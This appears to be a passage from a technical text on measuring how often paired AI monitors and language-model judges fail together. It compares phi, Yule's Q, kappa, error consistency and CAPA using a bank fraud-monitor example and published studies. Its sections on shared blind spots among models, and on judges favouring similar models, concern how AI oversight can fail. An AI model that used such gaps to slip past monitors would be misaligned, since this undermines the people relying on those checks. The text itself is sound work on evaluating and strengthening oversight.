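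Reviewers who recheck every joint failure should also recheck a random sample of the other cases, because otherwise the corrections can only lower the count of joint failures. Statistical models can also allow for imperfect labels, but they need extra assumptions. For the Oxford data, Fanshawe and colleagues assumed that hospital records sometimes missed a cancer but never reported one that wasn't there. Their estimate of the share of cancers that one test detects fell from 90% to 82%. Their estimate of φ among cancer patients was 0.56, with a 95% range from 0.07 to 0.93, so the data hardly constrain it.

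A model may run out of time or return text that the software cannot parse. If engineers count these unreadable answers as "no flag", two monitors that both break down on very long inputs will appear to share a blind spot in judgement. If engineers drop those rows, they may remove cases that both monitors would fail on in use. It is safer to mark unreadable answers separately in the table and then count them as the live system would treat them. For example, if the bank holds a payment whenever a monitor gives no verdict, an unreadable answer on a fraudulent payment is not a miss.

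Near-duplicates make a test look larger than it is. A thousand frauds that a program generated from 50 templates may contain little more information than 50 frauds, and each template that both monitors miss adds twenty joint misses. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* had 1,101 checkpoints from only 300 training runs, so it used a cluster bootstrap to calculate the uncertainty. In this method, analysts repeatedly draw whole groups of related cases at random, with replacement, and recalculate the result each time. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which groups were in the test. Conclusions about models in general also require resampling the models, because different pairs can share a member.

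Finally, randomness in the models' outputs can make dependence look weaker than it is. Suppose the same 10% of frauds are hard for two monitors, and each monitor misses each of those half the time and never misses any others. The monitors have the same weakness, but φ between single runs is only 0.47, because chance decides which of the hard frauds each monitor misses on a given run.

### Repeated runs as a reference level

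Running one of those monitors twice would also give a φ of 0.47, so the second monitor adds no more than a second run of the first, even though 0.47 might suggest that the two are fairly diverse. Engineers can check for this by running each member at least twice on every case and calculating φ between its own runs. If two members have similar miss rates, the second adds more than a repeat run only if φ between the members is clearly lower than φ between repeats.

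The Oxford stool test is a repeat of this kind. If the two rounds missed cancers independently, the first round's detection rate implies that together they would detect 99% of cancers. They detected nine out of ten, the same number as the first round alone, but ten cancers are too few to show whether the misses were independent. The patients without cancer provide stronger evidence against independence, because both rounds gave a false alarm for 63 of them, compared with about 11 expected if false alarms were independent.

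Apollo Research found that averaging scores from different models consistently came closer to the reference severities than averaging repeated scores from one model. Different models' biases partly offset each other, which doesn't happen when one model's scores all share the same bias. The largest models gained little from repeats because their scores hardly changed between runs. Mixing also helped the strongest models only slightly. Opus 4.8 alone had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference, adding GPT-5.5 raised it to 0.91, and adding Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.92. Apollo chose these combinations using the same data it scored them on, so the true gains are probably even smaller.

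### How many bad cases a test needs

Suppose a test contains n independent bad cases and the panel's joint miss rate is q. The chance of seeing no joint miss is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So if a test finds no joint miss, the 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon with no complications in 300 operations still cannot rule out a rate just below 1%.

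The required number of cases grows quickly, and a single joint miss increases it by more than half:

| Joint miss rate to confirm | Bad cases needed with no joint miss | Bad cases needed with one joint miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Only bad cases count towards these totals. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, the bank would have to examine 30 million payments to find 30,000 frauds. The panel also needs to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true joint miss rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of checking 30,000 frauds without a joint miss. At 1 in 100,000, it has a 74% chance.

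Smaller tests cannot rule out substantial dependence. If two monitors that each miss 1% of frauds have no joint miss in 1,000 frauds, their joint rate could still be 0.3%. That is thirty times the rate under independence and would make φ about 0.29. Apollo's data included only 45 trajectories with the top severity of 10. If two monitors had no joint miss on those 45, their joint miss rate on such trajectories could still be 6%.

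### Why testing cannot confirm independence at very low rates

Some designers need failure rates far below 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered systems such as aircraft controls, which may have to fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Observing one failure would take over a million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. N-version programming seems to offer the shortcut that Salako and Strigini described, of multiplying failure rates that are large enough to measure. By that calculation, a majority vote among three versions that each fail once in a million executions would fail about three times in a trillion.

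The shortcut depends entirely on the versions failing independently. The vote fails whenever two versions fail together, so the system fails at least as often as the pair most likely to fail together. To show that the system fails less than once in a billion missions, engineers have to show that each pair fails together less often than that, and measuring this directly again requires the million years of testing.

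A long test without joint failures can also mislead. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and failures are independent, a given pair would fail together once in ten billion hours. If joint failures actually occurred once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably still produce none, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300. As Butler and Finelli argued, experiments like Knight and Leveson's can refute independence when joint failures are common enough to observe, but they cannot establish it for systems that almost never fail.

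A later version of the paper, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describes an exception. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could test it to this standard in about 16 months. Ashmore (2014) likewise argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case.

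Engineers can run many copies of a language-model monitor at once, so computing time is less of an obstacle than finding enough distinct, correctly labelled bad cases. A large bank could collect 30,000 frauds to check a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000, though this would be expensive. But if the bank had five monitors that each miss 1% of frauds, and multiplied those rates to claim that only one fraud in ten billion gets past all five, it would need 30 billion frauds to confirm the claim.

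## Measures for a pair of models

For each case in a failure table, two members have one of four joint outcomes: both fail, only the first fails, only the second fails, or neither fails. Counting the rows with each outcome gives a 2 by 2 table, and the usual measures for a pair are all calculated from those four counts.

Suppose the bank tests two monitors, A and B, on 1,000 frauds. A misses 100 of them, B misses 120, and both miss the same 60:

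| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A misses** | a = 60 | b = 40 | 100 |
| **A catches** | c = 60 | d = 840 | 900 |
| **Total** | 120 | 880 | n = 1,000 |

### Six measures from one table

| Measure | Formula | Range | A and B | If misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | (b + c) / n | 0 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.196 |
| Double-fault rate | a / n | 0 to 1 | 0.06 | 0.012 |
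| Phi | (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) | −1 to 1 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Yule's Q | (ad − bc) / (ad + bc) | −1 to 1 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 2(ad − bc) / ((a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)) | −1 to 1 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Jaccard overlap | a / (a + b + c) | 0 to 1 | 0.375 | 0.058 |

A and B disagree on 100 frauds, about half as many as two independent monitors with the same miss rates would.

Their double-fault rate is five times the rate under independence, and phi measures the same excess as a correlation.

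Yule's Q, which the statistician Udny Yule introduced in 1900, compares the odds that A misses a fraud when B misses it with the odds when B catches it. Among the frauds B misses, A misses 60 and catches 60, so the odds of a miss are 1 to 1. Among those B catches, A misses 40 and catches 840, so the odds are 1 to 21. A's odds of a miss are therefore 21 times as high when B misses the fraud as when B catches it. Warrens (2008), in *On association coefficients for 2 × 2 tables*, shows that Q is this odds ratio rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Here Q is (21 − 1) / (21 + 1), or 0.91.

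Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and psychologists use it to compare two people who rate the same subjects. A and B agree on 90% of the frauds. Independent monitors with A's and B's miss rates would agree on 80.4%, mostly because both would catch the fraud. A and B's agreement therefore exceeds chance by 9.6 percentage points out of a possible 19.6, which gives a kappa of 0.49. If two members have equal failure rates, kappa equals phi. Otherwise, kappa is a little closer to zero.

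The Jaccard overlap is the number of frauds that both monitors miss divided by the number that at least one misses, here 60 out of 160. Ecologists use it to measure how often two species live in the same places, leaving out places where neither lives. Its value under independence depends on the monitors' miss rates. It would be 0.058 for A and B, but 0.33 for two monitors that each miss half of all frauds, so an overlap of 0.33 could mean independence or strong dependence.

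Anyone comparing published figures should check whether 1 stands for a failure or a success. Kuncheva and Whitaker code a correct answer as 1. Swapping the codes does not change disagreement, phi, Q or kappa, but it makes a formula for joint failures count joint successes instead. For A and B, this would change the double-fault rate from 0.06 to 0.84 and the Jaccard overlap from 0.375 to 0.89.

### Disagreement, double fault and the error rate

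Disagreement alone does not measure failure independence, as shown by the two earlier pairs that each disagreed on 18% of frauds. Suppose the bank tests another pair, C and D, on the same 1,000 frauds as A and B. C and D each miss 50 frauds, and they share no misses. Their disagreement is 0.10, the same as for A and B, but their double-fault rate is 0, compared with 0.06 for A and B.

The two pairs can have the same disagreement because their error rates differ. Rearranging the earlier formula for disagreement, p₁ + p₂ minus twice the joint failure rate, gives the average of the two failure rates:

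mean error rate = double-fault rate + ½ × disagreement

For A and B, 0.11 = 0.06 + 0.05, and for C and D, 0.05 = 0 + 0.05. The identity is exact for any pair if disagreement means that one model is right and the other wrong. On questions with several answer options, two models can give different wrong answers, which count as double faults here.

If the mean error rate is fixed, disagreement and the double-fault rate each determine the other. Suppose the bank considers replacing B with another monitor that also misses 12% of frauds but disagrees with A on 16% of them. The new double-fault rate is the mean error rate minus half the disagreement, 0.11 − 0.08 = 0.03, so the bank doesn't need to count joint misses. Each two-point increase in disagreement lowers the double-fault rate by one point, so ranking such replacements from best to worst by either measure gives the same order.

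The same relation holds for the averages over all pairs in a larger panel. *An analysis of diversity measures* (Tang, Suganthan and Yao, 2006) expresses disagreement and the double-fault rate in terms of the members' average accuracy and the sum, over all cases, of the squared number of members that fail. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026), a preprint on voting among language models, notes that one linear regression cannot estimate separate effects for the mean error rate, disagreement and the double-fault rate, because any two determine the third.

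If both members' failure rates are fixed, phi, Q, kappa and the Jaccard overlap also add no information beyond the double-fault rate. The failure rates and the size of the test determine the row and column totals of the table, so the double-fault rate is enough to fill in all four cells. All four measures rise as the double-fault rate rises. The choice of measure therefore affects a comparison only when the pairs have different failure rates.

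Kuncheva and Whitaker built 14,700 teams of three classifiers to tell benign from malignant breast tumours, giving each classifier in a team a different subset of the same ten measurements. Averaged over the pairs in each team, phi had a rank correlation of 0.98 with Q and −0.97 with disagreement, so these three measures put the teams in nearly the same order of diversity. The double-fault rate correlated less strongly with both phi (0.72) and disagreement (−0.56).

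Accuracy can account for most of the variation in pairwise diversity scores. Kim tested 30 language models on multiple-choice questions and formed all 4,060 sets of three. The accuracy of a set's best member and its members' average accuracy together explained 92% of the variation in the sets' ranks on disagreement, 86% on the double-fault rate and 56% on the Jaccard overlap. Ranking these sets by disagreement therefore largely ranks them by accuracy, with the weaker sets appearing more diverse.

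Kim also examined a score called "strict diversity", the share of questions on which at least one of two models is wrong. It equals disagreement plus the double-fault rate, so it rises when two models share more failures and their disagreement stays the same. Across the sets of three, its rank correlation with the average error rate was 0.99. The score is still useful because it would be the bank's miss rate if the bank blocked a payment only when both monitors flagged it. For A and B, that rate is 16%.

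### The ceiling on phi

Phi can reach 1 only if two members fail on exactly the same cases, which is impossible when one fails more often than the other. Let p₁ be the smaller failure rate and p₂ the larger. The joint failure rate cannot exceed p₁, because the better member has no more failures to share. Substituting p₁ for the joint rate in the definition of phi gives the ceiling:

φ_max = (p₁ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)) = √( p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)) )

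For failure rates of 1% and 10%, φ_max is 0.30.

Two pairs of monitors can have the same φ even when adding the second monitor helps in only one of the pairs. Suppose a strong monitor misses 10 of 1,000 frauds, and a weak one misses 100, including the same 10. The weak monitor catches nothing that the strong one missed, yet φ is only 0.30. If two other monitors each miss 100 of the 1,000 frauds and also have a φ of 0.30, they miss 37 in common, so the second catches 63 of the 100 that the first missed.

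Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, illustrate the problem with the smallpox epidemic of 1892–93 in Leicester. Of 199 vaccinated patients, 2 died, compared with 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients. Most people would call this a strong relation, but φ is only 0.23, while Q is 0.86. Given the group sizes and the number of deaths, φ could not have exceeded 0.28. Pohle and colleagues conclude that φ measures how close two events are to being the same event, and that it often understates how strongly one depends on the other.

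A simple correction is to divide φ by its ceiling. The square roots cancel, leaving:

corrected φ = (joint failure rate − p₁p₂) / (p₁ − p₁p₂)

For A and B, the corrected φ is (0.06 − 0.012) / (0.10 − 0.012), or 0.55. Ali (2026) derives an interpretation of this value in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, a preprint on pairs of language models. If B's misses were independent of A's, B would catch 88 of the 100 frauds that A misses. It catches 40, and 1 − 40/88 is 0.55. A corrected φ of 0 means that the weaker member catches as many of the stronger one's misses as an independent member would, and a value of 1 means that it catches none.

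Psychologists call this quantity Loevinger's H, and for pairs with positive dependence it equals Cole's coefficient from ecology. Warrens proves that kappa and several related measures also equal H once they are rescaled so that independence gives 0 and the highest possible value is 1. For A and B, kappa can be at most 0.90, and dividing the measured kappa by this maximum gives 0.55 again. A and B would disagree on 19.6% of frauds if they were independent, and they must disagree on at least 2% because their miss rates differ by 2 percentage points. The observed disagreement of 10% is also 55% of the way from 19.6% to 2%.

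Ali had ten open-weight language models answer 3,000 difficult multiple-choice questions 24 times each, and took each model's most common answer. Across the 45 pairs, φ ranged from 0.37 to 0.71 before the correction and from 0.48 to 0.78 after it. Uncorrected φ was misleadingly low for pairs with a large gap in accuracy, and was almost useless for predicting how much a pair gained from combining its votes. On 98 questions in digital forensics, some pairs had a corrected φ of 1 because the weaker model solved nothing that the stronger one had failed on. Two models' most common answers were always wrong on these questions, which left φ undefined for the 17 pairs that included either model, because the formula divides by zero if one member always fails or never does.

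A pair can have a high corrected φ and still be safe. The strong and weak monitors above have a corrected φ of 1, the highest possible value, but together they miss only 10 frauds, while the two equal monitors have a corrected φ of 0.30 and miss 37. The correction helps in deciding whether the weaker member contributes anything, but the double-fault rate determines the bank's losses.

A ceiling below 1 can be appropriate for a measure of agreement. Warrens notes that two raters who say "yes" at different rates do not fully agree, so the measure arguably should not reach 1. A company that wants two language-model judges to apply the same standard would want kappa to fall when one is stricter. A bank looking for a second monitor is instead concerned with shared failures, and a monitor can be much stricter or more lenient than the first and still share as many failures with it as their failure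 rates allow.

### When failures are rare

Q has no such ceiling, but it reaches its extremes too easily. As Pohle and colleagues explain, two events count as perfectly dependent whenever any of the four cells is zero, and Q is then 1 or −1. C and D have no joint misses, so their Q is −1, but two independent monitors with the same miss rates would also have none in about 7% of such tests.

The problem grows as failures become rarer. Suppose two independent monitors each miss 10 of 1,000 frauds. On average they would both miss 0.1 frauds, so about nine tests in ten would find no joint miss and give a Q of −1, which looks like perfect negative dependence. If a test finds one joint miss, Q is 0.85. That one fraud moves φ only from −0.01 to 0.09. Statisticians sometimes avoid empty cells by adding half a case to every cell, but when there are no joint misses here, that changes Q from −1 to 0.63.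 The test contains too little information about joint misses for Q to be useful.

A high Q does not mean that most failures are shared, even when there are enough cases to estimate Q well. A and B have a Q of 0.91, and B misses 60% of the frauds A misses. Two monitors that each miss 1% of frauds could have the same Q, but each would miss only about 15% of the frauds the other misses.

Kappa prevents the common mistake of reading high agreement as dependence when failures are rare. Two independent monitors that each miss 1% of frauds have the same result on 98% of them because both usually catch the fraud, and their kappa is correctly 0. However, when failures are rare, kappa depends on very few cases. In a test where each monitor misses 10 of 1,000 frauds, every additional joint miss raises kappa by about 0.1. Kappa also has a lower ceiling than φ when failure rates differ. For rates of 1%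 and 10%, it cannot exceed 0.17.

Failures can also become rare because someone adds easy cases to the test. Suppose the bank adds 9,000 simple frauds that A and B both catch:

| Measure for A and B | Original 1,000 frauds | With 9,000 easy frauds added |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Double-fault rate | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| Double-fault rate divided by its value under independence | 5 | 50 |
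| Phi | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Yule's Q | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The monitors are the same in both columns and miss the same frauds. Only the Jaccard overlap stays constant, because it does not depend on the number of frauds that both monitors catch. The ratio to independence rises tenfold, so a claim that two models fail together "50 times more often than chance" may mostly reflect how many easy cases were in the test. If the bank receives nine easy frauds for every one of the original kind, the second column is the right column for estimating its losses.

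### Which measure to report

Kuncheva and Whitaker recommended Q because it is easy to calculate and is 0 under independence. They worked with classifiers that make many mistakes, including simulated ones that were right only 60% or 70% of the time, so empty cells were less of a concern. For monitors that rarely miss, Q is a poor choice. Bian and Chen (2019), in *When does Diversity Help Generalization in Classification Ensembles?*, observe that no diversity measure has proved superior to the rest. That is unsurprising, since they answer different questions, and it is easier to start from the decision:

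| What the bank needs to decide | What to report | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the pair misses few enough frauds when either flag blocks a payment | Double-fault rate with its 95% range | 6.0% (4.6% to 7.7%) |
| Whether to add B to A | Share of A's misses that B catches | 40% |
| Whether it can multiply the two miss rates | Double-fault rate beside the product | 6.0% and 1.2% |
| Which of several pairs with different miss rates is closest to independence | Corrected φ | 0.55 |
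| How many frauds will reach a human who settles conflicts | Disagreement | 10% |
| Whether two judges apply the same standard | Kappa | 0.49 |
| How similar two lists of missed frauds are | Jaccard overlap | 0.375 |

Before adding B, the bank also has to count the extra false alarms, using the separate table for honest payments. If a flag from either model blocks a payment, the pair's false-alarm rate is the double-fault rate plus the disagreement rate in that table.

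Disagreement is easier to measure than the double-fault rate when each monitor can only flag a case or not flag it, because engineers can count disagreements without knowing which cases are bad. A bank can therefore track disagreement on live payments, where the true labels may arrive months later or not at all. But a fall in disagreement could mean that both monitors have improved or that they have started to miss the same frauds, and the bank needs labelled cases to tell which.

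The four counts are the most useful thing to publish for a single pair, because readers can calculate all six measures from them. By contrast, a reader who knows only that φ is 0.30 on 1,000 frauds cannot tell whether the pair missed 10 of them or 37.

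## Correcting agreement for accuracy, difficulty and shared wrong answers

Two accurate models often give the same answer merely because both are right, so agreement can mislead. The Colombian law benchmark has 305 four-option multiple-choice questions, and its developers grouped the fifteen models by how often they chose the same option. Claude Opus 4.5 ended up beside Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has the same developer as Opus. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that shared answers reflect shared competence more than shared origins. But accuracy alone would make Opus agree with Gemini more often than with Sonnet. Gemini was right on 90.5% of the questions, Opus on 86.9% and Sonnet on 80.3%. If the three models answered independently and chose at random among the wrong options when they erred, Opus would still agree with Gemini on 79%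 of questions and with Sonnet on only 71%.

The usual correction compares observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. The result depends on what counts as agreement and on how the independent models are assumed to behave.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether image-recognition networks recognise objects in the same way as people. Two systems can be equally accurate and still work quite differently, so they compared errors image by image. Their measure, error consistency, is Cohen's kappa calculated from whether each answer is right or wrong:

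error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, the expected agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on about 64 questions and both be wrong on about 4, so they would agree on 68%. If they are instead both right on 72 and both wrong on 12, they agree on 84%, and their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% by chance, so the same 84% agreement would give an error consistency of only 0.11.

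Geirhos and colleagues tested sixteen networks on altered pictures, such as silhouettes, line drawings, and images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. On the images with conflicting shape and texture, error consistency averaged 0.33 between people but was only 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. The networks were more consistent with each other than people were. Two networks from different families, one with 18 layers and the other with 121, had the highest value, 0.79. Geirhos and colleagues warned that ensembles of such networks may therefore be less effective than their builders want.

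Some of the experiments had only 160 images per observer, so two independent observers can easily have an error consistency anywhere between about −0.15 and 0.15. Geirhos and colleagues found this range by simulating independent observers. They did not use Cohen's original formula for the uncertainty of kappa because it is wrong, although influential publications still use it.

They also point out that kappa corrects for accuracy but can still depend on it. Independent models score about 0 at any accuracy, but dependent models' scores can change with their accuracy, as happened when the bank added 9,000 easy frauds to its test.

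Error consistency also does not depend on which wrong answer each system gives. The networks were right on only 14% to 38% of the line drawings, so they were often wrong together. If one network labeled a drawing of a car as a dog and another labeled it as a chair, error consistency counted that as agreement.

### CAPA

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended error consistency to distinguish between different wrong answers and to use the probability that a model assigns to each option. The resulting metric, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), has the same form as kappa but redefines observed and expected agreement.

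The observed agreement on a question is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. It equals the product of the two models' probabilities for each option, summed over all options. The observed agreement for the whole test is the average over all questions.

The expected agreement for questions with k options is:

expected agreement = ā₁ā₂ + (1 − ā₁)(1 − ā₂) / (k − 1)

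Here ā is the average probability a model assigns to the correct option. The formula assumes that independent models spread the rest of their probability evenly over the k − 1 wrong options.

If the probabilities are unavailable, analysts can assign 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the others. For the two models that are each right on 80 of 100 questions, with four options per question, the result depends on the 12 questions that both get wrong:

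| Wrong answers on those 12 questions | Questions with the same answer | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 84 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| The same on 4, as random choice would give | 76 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Never the same | 72 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

CAPA is positive even in the last row, because the models are both right on 72 questions, whereas independent models would both be right on 64. A yes-or-no decision has only one wrong answer, so CAPA calculated from such decisions equals error consistency.

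Using probabilities rather than only the chosen answers can greatly change the result. Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions and two options, A and B. One model assigns A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other assigns it 0.7 and 0.6. The correct answer is A for the first question and B for the second. Both models choose A twice, so their error consistency is 1. Their observed agreement under CAPA is 0.61 and their expected agreement is 0.505, which gives a CAPA of 0.21.

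Goel and colleagues consider the lower figure more accurate because the models differ in confidence. But CAPA can also be low for models that don't differ at all. Suppose two identical copies assign 0.6 to the correct option on every two-option question. Their observed and expected agreement are both 0.52 (0.36 + 0.16), so their CAPA is 0. But if the panel uses each copy's most probable answer, the copies will always agree. Engineers should therefore calculate CAPA from the answers the panel uses.

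### Similar judges, teachers and students

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether language-model judges favour models that resemble them. They gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult questions in 14 subjects, once with answer options and once without. They calculated each model's CAPA with each of nine judges from the answers to the version with options. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had been right 41% of the time on the version with options and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

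Goel and colleagues correlated the scores each judge gave models with its similarity to those models, and found an average correlation of 0.84. This could be largely because better models are more similar to the judges and also deserve higher scores. When they held accuracy constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. This is still good evidence that a judge's score depends partly on similarity. Showing that similarity causes the higher scores would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

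In the second experiment, Goel and colleagues trained small models on a task and then used their labels to train larger "student" models. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the small models had an average accuracy of 79.2%, and training raised the students' average from 75.1% to 82.5%. Students improved more on tasks where their CAPA with the small model was lower. The correlation between CAPA and improvement was −0.85, but only −0.35 after allowing for the gap in accuracy.

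The students also learned some things that only the small models had got right. Goel and colleagues looked at test cases that the small model got right but a student trained on correct labels got wrong. The student trained on the small model's labels got 42% of these right. Training on a different random half of the data changed only about 10% of predictions, so chance is unlikely to explain most of these correct answers.

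Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same band. CAPA was higher among the more accurate models on both MMLU-Pro and a second collection of reasoning tasks. They see this as a risk for AI oversight because stronger models would share more blind spots.

Some of the rise would occur even if models were not becoming more alike in any deeper sense. A weak model that often guesses makes scattered errors, while a strong model's few errors are mostly on questions that mislead many models. Goel and colleagues checked for difficulty and found that average similarity was nearly the same on easy and hard questions, with a slight increase on the hardest. But they averaged over models of all strengths, so their check doesn't show whether strong models are still more similar than weak ones on questions of equal difficulty.

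### Agreement when both models are wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. They took only the questions that both models got wrong and calculated how often the two gave the same wrong answer. Two of their datasets came from public leaderboards, one run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University:

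| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032, most with ten options | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042, all with four options | 60% | 33% |

Nearly all pairs of models exceeded the random rate of agreement. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, a model from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

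For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand, subtracted their ratings from each model's, and correlated the differences across models. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. This probably overstates how similar the models' errors are, because any mistake in a human rating shifts both models' differences in the same direction. Even models with independent errors would show a correlation of 0.5 if the human ratings were as noisy as each model's.

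Kim and colleagues then used regression to find which pairs of models agreed most. On Hugging Face, agreement when both were wrong was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two with the same base architecture. It was 5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On Helm, the same difference in accuracy added 13.6 points, while sharing a company added only 2.2. In the résumé data, the effect of sharing a company was too small to distinguish from chance. The regressions treated pairs as independent observations, although every Hugging Face model belongs to 348 pairs, so the published standard errors are probably too small.

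Kim and colleagues conclude that models are converging in their errors as they improve. The measure could rise for another reason, however, because better models are wrong together on a different set of questions. Suppose a test has 900 ordinary questions, on which wrong answers are random, and 100 trap questions, on which every model that errs chooses the same tempting option. All errors are independent within each type of question:

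| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's error rate on ordinary questions | 40% | 5% |
| Each model's error rate on trap questions | 80% | 60% |
| Questions that both get wrong | 208 | 38 |
| Questions with the same wrong answer | 112 | 37 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 54% | 96% |

Agreement rises sharply only because the stronger pair makes few errors outside the traps. The number of shared wrong answers falls by two-thirds. Kim and colleagues calculated how often two models agreed on questions that at least one of them got wrong. By this measure, the same increase in accuracy raised agreement by 8 points on Helm and about 2 on Hugging Face. They acknowledge that neither their metric nor CAPA accounts for some questions being harder than others, or for some wrong answers being closer to the truth.

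#### Effects on judging and hiring

When one model's answers serve as the answer key for another, the score is how often the two models agree, so shared wrong answers count as correct. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 questions and a weaker model on 60. Both are right on 56, and they give the same wrong answer on 12. The judge gives the weaker model a score of 56 + 12, or 68%, which is 8 points too high. With the roles reversed, the stronger model would also score 68%, which is 12 points too low. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on both leaderboards. Judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company or family as the judge, and underrated more accurate ones.

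In a simulation of hiring, each firm used a language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, 75% would get none. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so rejecting them was not necessarily a mistake.

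In another simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Firms were best at hiring the applicants with the highest human ratings when they used the latest models from different companies. These models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their higher accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. When all firms used the same model, the few applicants who received offers had several to choose from, so applicants who found a job got one nearer the top of their own list.

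### Attractive wrong options

CAPA and the random baseline in Kim et al. both assume that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Under this assumption, two models that both get a Colombian law question wrong would choose the same wrong answer a third of the time. The reported average is 87%, but the paper doesn't explain how it was calculated. If it included questions that only one model got wrong, those would count as perfect agreement and raise the average.

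Wrong answers are unlikely to be spread evenly when question writers try to make wrong options tempting. Suppose that, among all models that miss a question, 80% choose option B, 10% choose C and 10% choose D. Two unrelated models that both miss it will choose the same option with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 66%. Agreement of 66% would therefore not be evidence of a connection between them, even though it is about twice the rate expected under an even spread. Each question needs its own baseline, which analysts can estimate from other models' answers to it.

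The hardest questions in the benchmark show how a question can cause shared errors. Two of them ask about a government resolution whose text the models did not receive. Another asks about a court ruling too recent for the models' training data, and one has an option that reads "thirty percent (10%)". On two questions that no model got right, the correct option was "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose a concrete answer instead.

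The reason wrong answers coincide, however, doesn't affect the result of a vote. Suppose six of fifteen models answer a question correctly. The correct answer wins if the other nine split evenly over three wrong options, because each of those gets only three votes, but it loses if all nine choose the same wrong option. Such concentrated errors help explain why the fifteen-model vote did worse than the best single model.

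At least one model was right on 98.4% of the benchmark's questions. This is weak evidence of complementary knowledge, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer on 98.7% of questions. The benchmark's developers nevertheless infer from the 98.4% figure that the models collectively know the answer.

### Whether to correct for difficulty

Correcting for accuracy still treats every case as equally hard. In the earlier example with ordinary and disguised frauds, the two monitors' misses are independent within each type, so φ is 0 within each type, but it is 0.39 across all frauds. Which value the bank should use depends on what it wants to know.

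Suppose the bank tests two pairs of monitors on 900 ordinary and 100 disguised frauds. Every monitor misses 1% of the ordinary frauds and half of the disguised ones:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frauds that both miss | 0 | 0 |
| Disguised frauds that both miss | 25 | 40 |
| φ across all frauds | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| φ among disguised frauds | 0 | 0.60 |

The bank needs the uncorrected figures to predict its losses, because it receives both types of fraud. Pair 1's corrected φ of 0 doesn't justify multiplying the overall miss rates. The bank could multiply the miss rates within each type and add the results, but that gives the same 25 joint misses.

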